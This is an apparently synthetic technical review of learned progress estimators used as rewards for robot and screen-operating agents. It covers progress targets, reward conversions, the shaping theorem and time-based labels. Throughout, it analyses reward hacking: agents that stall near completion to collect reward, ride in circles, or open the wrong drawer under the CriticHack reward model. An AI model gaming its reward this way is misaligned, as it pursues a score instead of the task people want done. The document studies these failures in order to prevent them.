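# Competing definitions of task progress for learned agent reward models

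## What a progress estimator is and five things it can measure

A progress estimator is a learned model that scores how far a task has advanced. It takes a description of the task and what an agent has observed so far, usually camera images or screenshots, and outputs a number, often between 0 and 1. Developers use these scores to train agents that control robots or operate computers. Such agents learn partly by trial and error, and the score provides feedback while an attempt is still running. Developers also use the scores to discard poor stretches of training data and catch failing attempts early.

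"Progress" has no settled meaning in this field. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that even "reward" covers several different questions. An estimator's progress target is the quantity it learns to predict. At least five targets are in use: the fraction of a demonstration that has elapsed, the time left to the goal, discounted value, the probability of eventual success, and the fraction of subtasks completed. An agent that maximises one may behave quite differently from an agent that maximises another.

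### Policies, returns and rewards

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, nowadays a trained neural network. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Many training methods also apply a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return.

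A value function gives the expected return from a state if a particular policy acts from then on, so the value depends on the policy as well as the state. A half-folded shirt has a higher value under a policy that folds well than under one that tends to drop things.

Agents rarely learn from rewards alone. They usually begin by imitating a demonstrator, the person or policy whose recorded executions serve as training data. Much of the data for progress estimators comes from the same recordings, so it also reflects the demonstrator's pace and habits.

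A sparse reward arrives only at the end of the task and is typically 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while a dense reward arrives at every step.

### Why a reward at the end gives little guidance

A sparse reward is easy to specify and close to what people want from the agent. However, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that all failed attempts receive the same total reward, so the agent has no guidance until it first reaches the goal. On a long task, that can take many attempts.

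The loss is easy to calculate for group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language-model agents. The policy makes a group of attempts at one task, and GRPO weights each attempt by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and every weight is exactly zero, as *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) emphasises. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected share of groups lost this way as (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of success and G is the number of attempts in a group. For groups of eight, the loss is 66% when the policy succeeds 5% of the time and 92% when it succeeds 1% of the time. Discarding such groups is tolerable on shorter tasks, but on long tasks it would remove most of the data early in training,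 when the policy is weakest.

Groups that contain a success also lose information. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and disable all the other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. Another moves the wake-up alarm and disables the gym alarm but leaves the work alarm on. Both earn zero, so if another attempt in the group succeeds, training discourages these two equally.

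Developers want a learned progress score to fill this gap. In *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot has to flatten a garment and fold it. Suppose a grasp slips partway through and the wrinkles come back. This is a setback, a change that undoes progress already made. A reward given at the end depends only on whether the garment ended up folded. A good progress score would rise as the cloth flattens, drop at the slip and rise again as the robot recovers, so that training could credit the smoothing and discourage the slip.

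The stages of a task are often easier to name on a computer screen. *PROGRM* (2025), which presents a progress estimator for agents that operate apps and websites, uses the example of booking a flight. The agent searches for flights, picks one, enters the passenger's details and pays. If the payment fails, an end-only reward marks down every step, including a good search. A progress estimator can credit the search when it happens. The estimator in *PROGRM* uses the current screen and all the agent's past actions. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for including the history: the same observation can correspond to different amounts of progress, depending on the task and what has already happened.

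A dense score can be added to the reward at the end of a task. *ClawGUI* (2026) does this for screen agents, combining a 1 or 0 for the outcome with a learned score for each action based on the screenshots before and after it. However, success in a multi-step purchase is difficult to verify automatically, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). In such cases, a learned model may have to judge the outcome as well.

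### The five progress targets

In the table below, t is the current step, T is the last step of the recording or attempt, and s is the current state. S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. E is an average over the ways the attempt could continue.

| Progress target | Formula | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed fraction | t / T | Successful demonstrations; the timestamps are the labels |
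| Steps-to-go | E[T − t], where T is the step that reaches the goal; lower is better | Recordings that reach the goal |
| Discounted value | E[γ^(T−t) · S], with γ below 1 | Successful and failed attempts, with their outcomes and lengths |
| Success probability | E[S], if a named policy continues from s | Attempts by that policy, with their outcomes, preferably several from the same state |
| Fraction of subtasks completed | (number of subtasks complete in s) / K, for K subtasks | A list of subtasks, and labels or automatic checks that show which are complete |

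Elapsed fraction is the easiest of these to label. Frame 300 of a 1,000-frame recording gets 0.3 without anyone having to look at it. Zhao and colleagues describe elapsed fraction as a common substitute where better labels are unavailable at scale.

Steps-to-go also comes directly from timestamps. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) train a robot model to predict how many steps separate an observation from a goal reached later in the same recording, and they use the mean of that prediction. They do not assume the demonstrators took the best route. In one of their examples, a robot has to push a peg into a socket, and the predicted number of steps rises when the robot drops the peg.

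Learning to estimate discounted value requires examples of failure, and demonstrations contain few. *GR-RL* (2025), a system that laces shoes with a two-armed robot, creates these examples from successful demonstrations. Its developers marked each moment when the human operator had to retry, and treated the recording up to that moment as a failed attempt.

The probability of success depends on which policy is completing the task. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) estimates it for mathematical reasoning in language models by having a specified policy finish the same partial solution several times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. This is practical with text but much less so with apps, because, as *PROGRM* points out, their simulators are resource-heavy and often cannot return to an earlier state. A less demanding method is to run whole attempts and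 assign each final result to the states along the way, as *V-VLAPS* (2026) does for a robot policy, with 1 for success before the time limit and 0 otherwise.

Measuring the fraction of subtasks completed requires someone to define the subtasks. Ma and colleagues rerun the task's acceptance checks after every turn and count the share that pass. Hu and colleagues give the subtasks different weights and withhold credit for any subtask whose prerequisites are incomplete. Neither group needs a learned estimator during training, because a program can inspect the files or the app's state directly. For tasks without such checks, *PROGRM* derives labels from the steps that successful recordings have in common. It labels each step by its position in that shared sequence, so the third of six steps gets 0.5.

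Three of the five measures are mathematically close. Success probability is the value function of a sparse reward with γ = 1, and discounted value is the same function with γ below 1. Steps-to-go is the negative of an undiscounted value function with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. All three therefore depend on the policy followed from the current state, and a score of 0.6 alone does not identify that policy.

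In a recording of a smooth success, the five quantities mostly move together, or at least do not contradict one another, so they are easy to confuse. They diverge in failed attempts. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) assigned a discounted value to every moment of 1,400 successful and failed robot attempts. In a successful attempt, this value was 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining, and in a failed attempt it was zero throughout. A linear fit on elapsed fraction explained about 3% of the variation in this value. The fraction of time remaining did exactly as well, since it is one minus the elapsed fraction. Elapsed fraction rises from 0 to 1 in both successful and failed attempts, so it carries very little information about which is under way.

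### Two routes to the same goal

A small invented task makes the differences easier to calculate. A robot has to complete two subtasks, setting a bowl on a table and then putting an egg in it. It can take two routes from the same start state. The careful route takes 20 steps and always succeeds, while the quick route takes 5 steps and succeeds 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, the robot places the bowl correctly and then breaks the egg. There is no second egg, so the attempt ends with one subtask complete.

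The demonstrators always took the careful route. Their recordings contain no quick attempts and no broken eggs.

The instruction is to get the egg into the bowl, with no deadline, so the careful route is better. It succeeds 100 times in 100, while the quick route succeeds 70 times in 100. Someone with plenty of eggs and little time might well prefer the quick route, but that preference would have to appear in the instruction.

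### Two tests of a sound reward

A reward is sound if maximising it yields the policy that best completes the task as specified, with no unstated preference. A progress score can fall short of this in two ways, and each needs its own test.

The first test is to work out which policy would earn the most reward if the estimator were exact. This tests the definition of progress and the way the score becomes a reward, and it requires no experiment. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The reward counts touches correctly, but touches are the wrong thing to count. Potential-based shaping, a restricted way of rewarding changes in a score, avoids this problem. In the egg task, a progress reward fails the first test if an agent with exact scores would earn the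 most by taking the quick route.

The second test is what happens when a policy trains against an estimator that makes mistakes, as every learned estimator does. Accuracy on recorded data is not enough, because training changes the policy, which then reaches states that were rare or absent in the recordings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about reward models for language models, where it explains why some answers score well even though people judge them poor. The egg task has the same problem, because an estimator that has seen only careful demonstrations has no data on broken eggs and can only extrapolate when it scores one.

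*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors can escape notice. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's own record of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points, and the change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error.

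Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given one success and one failure from the untrained policy's attempts, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was about 54%, barely above chance. The overall figure was high because most failures involved hardly any progress and scored low. Opening any drawer, even the wrong one, was an improvement on those failures. Robometer's score in this experiment was its estimate of the probability of success. An exact estimate would have given no reward for opening the wrong drawer.

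## How a progress score is turned into a reward

Before a progress score can train a policy, developers must choose a conversion, which is a rule for how much reward each step earns from the score. Two developers who use the same estimator but different conversions can end up with agents that behave quite differently, even if every score is exact.

### Four conversions and three attempts

Let Φ(s) be the score of the state before a step and Φ(s′) the score of the state after it. Four conversions cover most of what developers do:

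- Raw score: each step pays Φ(s′).
- Score minus a constant: each step pays Φ(s′) − c, and the episode ends when the task succeeds.
- Plain difference: each step pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the change in the score.
- Shaping plus task reward: each step pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), on top of a true task reward for success.

Three attempts at one task all start from a score of 0. The fast attempt reaches 0.5 and then 1, finishing in two steps. The slow attempt gains 0.2 a step and finishes in five. The waiting attempt reaches 0.5 and then 0.9, and stays at 0.9 until it is stopped at the 20-step limit. The table gives the return of each attempt without discounting (γ = 1) and with a strong discount (γ = 0.9). The constant is 1, the task reward is 1 for success, and in the shaping rows the score counts as 0 once an attempt has ended, as explained below.

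| Conversion | γ | Fast finish | Slow finish | Waits at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 17.60 |
| Raw score | 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.29 | 7.51 |
| Score minus 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −2.40 |
| Score minus 1 | 0.9 | −0.50 | −1.81 | −1.28 |
| Plain difference | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Plain difference | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Shaping plus task reward | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
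| Shaping plus task reward | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Using the raw progress score as the reward at every step encourages an agent to wait. Success ends the episode and stops the rewards, so an agent at 0.9 earns more by delaying success than by finishing quickly. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, avoids this problem in its rewards for completed stages by giving each completion bonus only once. A bulb that is in its socket stays there, so a reward at every step for a seated bulb would encourage the robot to stand beside it until time ran out.

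Subtracting a constant c from the progress score can make waiting unrewarding. With c = 1, the reward is negative at every step before completion, so an agent at 0.9 does best to finish at once. The constant has to be at least as high as any score at which the agent could wait. If c were 0.8, waiting at 0.9 would still earn a reward of 0.1 per step. This method also needs a way to detect success and stop the episode. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a frame-by-frame success prediction alongside its progress score, which could be used for this.

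The penalties favor speed, since the slow success loses four times as much as the fast one. They can also rank a failure above a success. With γ = 0.9, the waiting attempt does better than the slow success, because waiting at a progress score of 0.9 loses only 0.1 a step and most of that loss comes late, when it is discounted more. Without discounting, the order depends on the step limit. With a limit of 15 steps instead of 20, the waiting attempt would lose 1.9 and beat the slow success.

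The plain difference ranks the attempts correctly when γ = 1, since both successes earn 1 and waiting earns 0.9. With γ = 0.9, waiting earns slightly more than the slow success. This fault is milder than the raw score's, because an agent that can still finish from 0.9 always gains by finishing. It matters when the agent has to choose at the start between a quick route that leads to a dead end at 0.9 and a slow route that can be completed.

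Shaping plus a task reward is the only option that gives the waiting attempt no reward in both cases. When γ = 0.9, the fast success still earns more than the slow one, entirely because the task reward is discounted.

### Rewards for going in circles

When the reward is the difference between successive progress scores, an agent that gains 0.3 and then returns to its earlier score loses 0.3, so the round trip earns nothing without discounting. If a developer rewards gains but does not penalize losses, the agent can earn reward by repeating the round trip.

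In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

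Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a toy example. An agent on a track receives −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each round trip, and enough round trips give more reward than reaching the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 for each move back, a round trip gives −2, as it did before the bonus, and the agent no longer gains by repeating it.

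A reward can also prevent cycling without penalizing lost progress. For its ladder-climbing task, *Fiatlux* records the greatest height the robot has reached in the episode and gives a reward only when the robot exceeds it. The robot cannot collect a reward twice for climbing the same metre. But the reward does not fall when the robot slips down the ladder, so it cannot discourage slipping after the robot reaches a record height.

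### The shaping theorem

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add an extra reward without changing which policies are best. The result applies to a Markov decision process, a model of a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The developer chooses any function Φ that assigns a score, called a potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward when the agent moves from state s to state s′. The set of best policies stays the same if γ is the discount factor used in training. The paper also shows that some well-known failures of reward shaping came from extra rewards that did not have this form.

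The reason is a cancellation that mathematicians call telescoping. Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Over N steps the total is

γᴺΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where sₙ is the state after the N-th step.

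If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the scores are bounded, then the first term shrinks to zero as N grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount. As Klassen notes, this holds for poor policies as well as for the best one, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Without discounting, the first term does not shrink, and the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns no more reward. The potential of that state must be zero.

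Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the task, only potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are guaranteed not to produce a worse policy. An extra reward of any other form would mislead the agent in at least one possible task, though it may do no harm in the task at hand. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthened the result by showing that potential-based shaping is still the only safe additive term when the guarantee has to hold for only a much smaller set of possible dynamics. It also rederived versions in which the potential changes over time or depends on the action. The time-dependent version matters if developers keep updating an estimator while the policy trains.

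Since Φ can be any function, neither errors in a progress estimator nor a bias towards the demonstrators can change which policy is best under this conversion. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) used the distance to successive states of a single demonstration as the potential. In small grid worlds, its agent learned faster than one without the demonstration and still consistently found the best policy when the demonstration was poor.

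The theorem also implies that shaping preserves the flaws of the task reward. In the egg task from the previous section, a reward of 1 for success with γ = 0.9 gives the careful 20-step route a return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. The quick route succeeds only 70% of the time but has an expected return of about 0.46, because it takes five steps. The quick route is therefore best under this discounted reward, both before and after shaping.

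### What shaping can and cannot speed up

A guarantee about the best policy doesn't ensure that training will find it sooner. For learners that keep a table of estimated values, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates and then training on the task reward alone. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) builds on this equivalence, which comes from earlier work by Wiewiora. The progress score therefore provides a head start, and how much it helps depends on the initial estimates.

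Even when the potential is the value function of the best policy, how quickly the agent learns can depend on its initial value estimates. With this potential, every best action earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. An initial estimate of 0.01 worked well, but with estimates of 1 or −1 the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start above zero, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the best one. If they start well below zero, it may repeat the first mediocre action it tries.

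In practice the potential has to be learned. In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) trained a network to predict the discounted reward at a goal, using attempts by an agent that acted at random. They used the prediction as the potential and reduced the weight of the shaping term as training went on.

Discounting causes another difficulty for slow tasks. If the score rises from Φ to Φ + δ in one step, the shaping reward is γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative whenever δ is less than Φ(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose a robot completes a task in 1,000 steps, gaining 0.001 on each. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward turns negative once the score passes about 0.1, so the robot receives a small penalty on almost every good step. The total over the episode is still correct, and standing still would be penalized slightly more. But a learner that relies mainly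 on the sign of individual rewards could easily be misled.

### Where an episode ends

The cancellation above leaves the term γᴺΦ(sₙ), which vanishes only if the task continues indefinitely. Training episodes end, either at a terminal state or at a time limit. The agent's actions affect which state it ends in, so the term can change which policy is best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample. An agent can enter one of two states, and either ends the episode. The good state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the good state is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the other is worth 1,000γ. The agent therefore does better in the wrong state whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically every discount factor in use is.

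Grześ's remedy is to treat the potential as zero in the state where an episode stops, whether it stops because of success, failure or a step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in another episode where the agent passes through it. In the table of attempts, the robot that waited at 0.9 earns nothing, because it loses all its gains when the step limit stops it.

Setting the last shaping reward to zero, instead of the terminal state's potential, does not work because the cancellation then stops one state earlier and leaves γᴺ⁻¹ times the score of the second-to-last state. Without discounting, the slow success above would receive 1.8 and the fast one 1.5, only because the slow attempt makes its last move from a score of 0.8 and the fast one from 0.5. *AtomicRL* (2026), which trains robots on long tasks by dividing them into short ones, gives no shaping reward on the final step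 or at a timeout. It also changes the weight of the shaping term gradually during training, so any effect on the final policy depends on how much weight is left at the end. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also adds a learned progress score to a task reward, but assigns zero potential to terminal states.

The one exception is that, without discounting, the final states only need to share the same potential, whatever its value, because every attempt then gains the same amount. Learned scores rarely meet this condition because failed attempts end at many different scores.

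When the final potential is zero, shaping cannot give the agent a reason to finish. The last step of the slow success has a shaping reward of −0.8, and only the task reward of 1 makes it worthwhile. Müller and Kudenko make the more general point that the incentive to end at the goal has to come from the task reward. For a learner whose estimates start at zero, they recommend keeping the potential between 0 and the reward for reaching the goal, because a larger potential would make the agent's first success look like a loss.

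### Progress as the only reward

Many developers use a progress score because they have no reliable task reward, and the theorem is of little use to them. If the only reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) over an unlimited horizon, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀). A robot that folds the shirt gets the same return as one that throws it on the floor. This also holds in episodes that end, if developers set the final potential to zero as the theorem requires.

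Training on progress alone can therefore work only if the theorem's conditions do not hold. For example, the final score may be left as it is when an episode ends. The return is then γᴺΦ(sₙ) minus a constant, which favours ending early with a high score. With γ = 0.9, the fast success earns 0.81 and the slow one 0.59. But an attempt that fails irreparably after two steps, and ends there with a score of 0.9, earns 0.73, which is more than the slow success. What the agent learns therefore depends as much on the rule for ending episodes as on the score.

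The other possibility is a mismatch in the discount. Developers often pay the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the training method discounts later rewards. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) splits this reward into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ)Φ(s′) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

Over an unlimited horizon, the shaping reward in square brackets does not affect how policies rank. The ranking depends only on the leftover term, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is the raw score multiplied by a small constant. A discounted plain difference therefore ranks policies exactly as the raw score does, by rewarding the agent for being in high-scoring states.

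In an episode that ends, the uncancelled final term, γᴺΦ(sₙ), equals the remaining reward the agent would collect if it stayed in its final state forever. The plain difference therefore works like a raw score that continues after the episode is over. An agent that finishes at 1 in effect keeps receiving the reward for 1, so it has no reason to wait at 0.9. This is why the waiting attempt earns more than five times as much as the fast success under the raw score with γ = 0.9, but slightly less under the plain difference. It is also why reaching 0.9 quickly can be worth more than succeeding slowly, since the quick agent collects 0.9 from the second step on, while the slow attempt spends four steps at lower scores.

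Ghasemipour and colleagues use this split to explain their own reward, which is the plain difference in Φ, where Φ is the negative of the predicted steps-to-go. They call the leftover term the "core reward". They consider it an advantage because it keeps the robot in states from which the demonstrators could finish quickly, while leaving it free to reach the goal more efficiently than the demonstrators did. But the term also adds an unstated preference, because the robot earns more where the demonstrators were proficient, even if a route they never mastered would be safer. How strong this effect is depends on γ, which Ghasemipour and colleagues set to 0.9.

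Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that dense rewards added without this kind of analysis can create a "semantic trap", in which the reward changes the best policy and the agent pursues high scores at intermediate steps instead of completing the task. Their system uses the discounted form of shaping to avoid this.

### What the final score has to get right

Without discounting, the leftover term disappears and the return from the plain difference is the final score minus the first. If the starting state is fixed, the agent's task is to end in the state with the highest expected score, regardless of the route or the time taken. *Fiatlux* likewise describes its progress rewards as reflecting where the episode ended, not the best point it reached. The total of these rewards also has a fixed ceiling however long the episode runs, unlike the total when the raw score is used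 as the reward.

When the reward at each step is the change in score, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. The total therefore depends heavily on how the estimator scores endings, especially those of failed and unfinished attempts. For example, a robot holding a plate just above a rack might have a score of 0.9. If it lowers the plate, it has an 80% chance of succeeding and scoring 1, and a 20% chance of dropping to 0.2 because the plate slips. The expected final score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the robot earns more on average by holding the plate at 0.9 until time runs out. It would never complete the task, even though each reward correctly measures the change in score.

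Hu and colleagues give up the guarantee of the shaping theorem so that different failures can earn different rewards. They still set the score to 1 exactly when the final check passes, so any successful attempt earns more than any failed one. If some policy can succeed every time, it also earns the most. The plate example also gives a score of 1 exactly when the final check passes, but it still favours the policy that never succeeds. When success is uncertain, a policy that sometimes succeeds can earn less on average than one that always fails.

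The risk is smaller when failed attempts score low. If no failure ends above 0.1, a policy that never succeeds can average at most 0.1, and any policy that succeeds more often than one time in ten does better. A separate bonus for success also reduces the risk. With a bonus of 1, lowering the plate would average 1.64, compared with 0.9 for holding it.

The simplest arrangement is a final score of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, including attempts that run out of time. The expected return is then the success rate minus a constant, and the reward is sound for a task whose only requirement is success. An estimate of the probability of success comes close to this, but it may not score timeouts as 0. Suppose the robot with the plate has an exact score of 0.8, the chance that it would succeed if it lowered the plate. Lowering the plate leaves the expected score at 0.8. Holding it until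 the time limit does too, unless the developer scores the timeout as 0.

The other definitions of progress treat failed endings differently. In the egg task, a broken egg leaves the fraction of subtasks completed at 0.5. Steps-to-go has no finite value, because the robot can no longer reach the goal. Elapsed fraction, taken literally, is 1 at the end of every attempt.

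## Progress as the elapsed fraction of a demonstration

In a successful recording of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the score rises linearly from about 0 to 1. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, define an expert's value function as this linear function. Zhang and colleagues state in their survey that such labels assume later states are closer to completion than earlier ones.

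The label is popular because it can be computed for any successful recording without manual annotation. Nie and colleagues used such labels to pretrain their progress model on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects. Sampling one frame per second would yield 72 million labels.

Models trained on these labels can be useful. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, trained a small monitor for robots that plan a batch of actions at a time. The monitor predicts how far the task will have advanced after the next few actions. If the predicted gain is too small, the robot discards the rest of the batch and plans again. On the hardest of three real tasks, packing hand cream, this raised success from 15 to 19 out of 30 attempts. On the easiest, success stayed at 90% and the robot needed 27% fewer planning calls. The monitor's score was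 not used as a reward, so training never pushed the robot towards states that the monitor scored too highly.

### The average position of the demonstrators

Similar scenes turn up at different points in different recordings, and a model that sees only the scene has to give them all one score. Under squared error, or the cross-entropy loss that Ye and colleagues use, the best prediction is the average label:

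f(s) = E[t/T | s],

where the average runs over all recorded frames that show state s. The score is therefore the average position of the demonstrators in their recordings when the scene looked like this.

Suppose two people are each recorded flattening a shirt and then folding it. The fast demonstrator spends 40 steps on each phase, so the flat shirt appears at step 40 of 80 and is labeled 0.5. The slow demonstrator takes 200 steps to flatten the shirt and 40 to fold it, so the same flat shirt is labeled 200/240, or 0.83. A model trained on both recordings predicts the average, 0.67, which matches neither label. The labels differ because the slow demonstrator spent a larger share of the time on flattening. If that demonstrator had spent 120 steps on each phase, the label would have been 0.5 again.

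The average is also taken over frames rather than demonstrators. If the slow demonstrator hesitates and leaves the shirt flat from step 191 to step 200, that recording contributes ten labels for the flat shirt while the fast one still contributes one, so the prediction rises to 0.79.

Ye and colleagues tested an extreme case of conflicting labels. They added a reversed copy to the end of each recording of a robot fetching drinks, so that the robot seems to complete the task and then undo it. Each scene appears twice, with two labels that average 0.5. The monitor learned nothing usable from these recordings, even though its inputs included the step number. Ye and colleagues conclude that time labels are valid only if each scene occurs at a single point in the task. Repetitive work doesn't meet this condition, and Ma and colleagues give wiping and stirring as examples.

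### Setbacks and short recordings

Developers often use a progress score to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate. They look at how much the score changes over a fixed number of steps, H. With time labels, as Zhao and colleagues show in their paper on UR-VC, the change is

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T,

which does not depend on t. In a 600-step recording with H = 30, every action gets 0.05, including the one where the grasp slips and the wrinkles come back. In a 300-step recording, every action gets 0.10. The difference between the recordings reflects only their length. A developer who kept the highest-scoring fifth of all actions would simply be keeping the shortest recordings.

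The labels have this fault, but a model trained on them may partly avoid it. Wrinkled cloth mostly appears early in other recordings, so a model that averages across recordings could give it a low score even when it appears late, after a slip. UR-VC does this averaging explicitly, before any training. For each frame, it searches the other recordings for similar-looking frames and averages their time labels. It takes at most one frame from each recording, so a demonstrator who hesitates doesn't get extra weight. A match's time label must also be within 0.3 of the frame's original label.

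Zhao and colleagues applied the method to 150 recordings of a robot flattening and folding garments, where 98% of frames had a close match in another recording. In 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the recording, or about 1.7 seconds, whereas the raw label never falls. Nobody measured the true state of the cloth, so this figure doesn't show whether the label falls at the right moments.

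The corrected labels still had a 0.98 correlation with elapsed time. The 0.3 limit guarantees part of that agreement and also restricts how large a setback the labels can show. If the robot crumples a nearly folded shirt at 0.8, the corrected label cannot go below 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues then trained two policies on the same 7,495 demonstrations. For one, they marked the 20% of frames with the largest corrected gains as positive examples, then prompted the robot for positive behaviour when running the policy. That policy succeeded in 142 of 180 attempts (79%), compared with 131 (73%) for the policy trained without marks. The gap of 11 successes could well be due to chance, especially with only one trained policy per condition, and 8 of the 11 came from one of the six table surfaces. They also did not train a policy with marks based on raw time labels, so the experiment cannot show that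 the correction improves on those labels.

### What remains after dividing by T

Dividing elapsed time by the demonstration's total length T removes the effect of the demonstrator's overall pace, so a recording uniformly slowed to half speed gets the same labels as one at full speed. The labels still depend on how demonstrators divided their time, because each phase earns reward in proportion to the time spent on it.

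Suppose demonstrators take 90 steps to line up a plug with its socket and 10 steps to push it in. A robot rewarded for changes in the score gets 0.9 for lining up the plug and 0.1 for inserting it, so it keeps 0.9 even if it never inserts the plug. If the demonstrators had lined up the plug in 10 steps, the same failed attempt would have earned 0.5. The reward for a failed attempt therefore depends on how long the demonstrators spent on each part of the task. One response is to use stage-based labels, which give each subtask its own share of the score.

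Another difficulty is that states the demonstrators never visited have no label. In *Progress Predicts Policy*, Zhong and Lee (2026) show mathematically that adding a smooth function to the score leaves the fit to the labels unchanged if the function is zero on every demonstrated state, but can change the scores everywhere else.

In Zhong and Lee's system, a robot moves in the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest. A model trained only on time labels put the frames of each demonstration in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Yet the directions it gave had little in common with the demonstrators' own commands, and the robot succeeded in 1 of 2,000 simulated attempts. This was partly because Zhong and Lee kept some components fixed during training. Under the same restriction, a model that also learned from the demonstrators' commands succeeded only 5% of the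 time. Still, near-perfect ordering of demonstrated states is little evidence of how well a model scores the states next to them.

### The two routes under time labels

In the egg task from the first section, the demonstrators always took the careful 20-step route, so each step on that route raises the score by 0.05. On the quick route (5 steps, 70% success), the finished state scores 1, but the definition gives no score to the broken egg or to unfamiliar states along the way. The table shows the lowest and highest average returns for the quick route if those unlabelled states can have any score between 0 and 1.

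| Conversion | γ | Careful route | Quick route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 10.5 | 0.7 to 5.0 |
| Score minus 1 | 1 | −9.5 | −4.3 to 0.0 |
| Plain difference | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Plain difference | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The preference for speed comes from the conversion to reward, not from the label itself. With the plain difference and no discounting, the careful route never receives less reward than the quick one. If the developer subtracts 1 at each step, or discounts the plain difference with γ = 0.9, the quick route receives more, whatever values the estimator gives the unfamiliar states. The raw score favours the careful route, but only because that route takes longer.

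Even in the favourable case, the careful route's lead is 0.3 × (1 − b), where b is the score of the broken egg. The lead is 0.3 when b = 0 but only 0.03 when b = 0.9, a difference that could easily disappear among the errors of a learned model. A developer who also labelled failed recordings by elapsed time would set b to 1 and remove the lead. Failed attempts do get high scores in practice. Zhong and Lee found that 30% of their finished system's failed attempts at some point came within a tenth of the score for completion.

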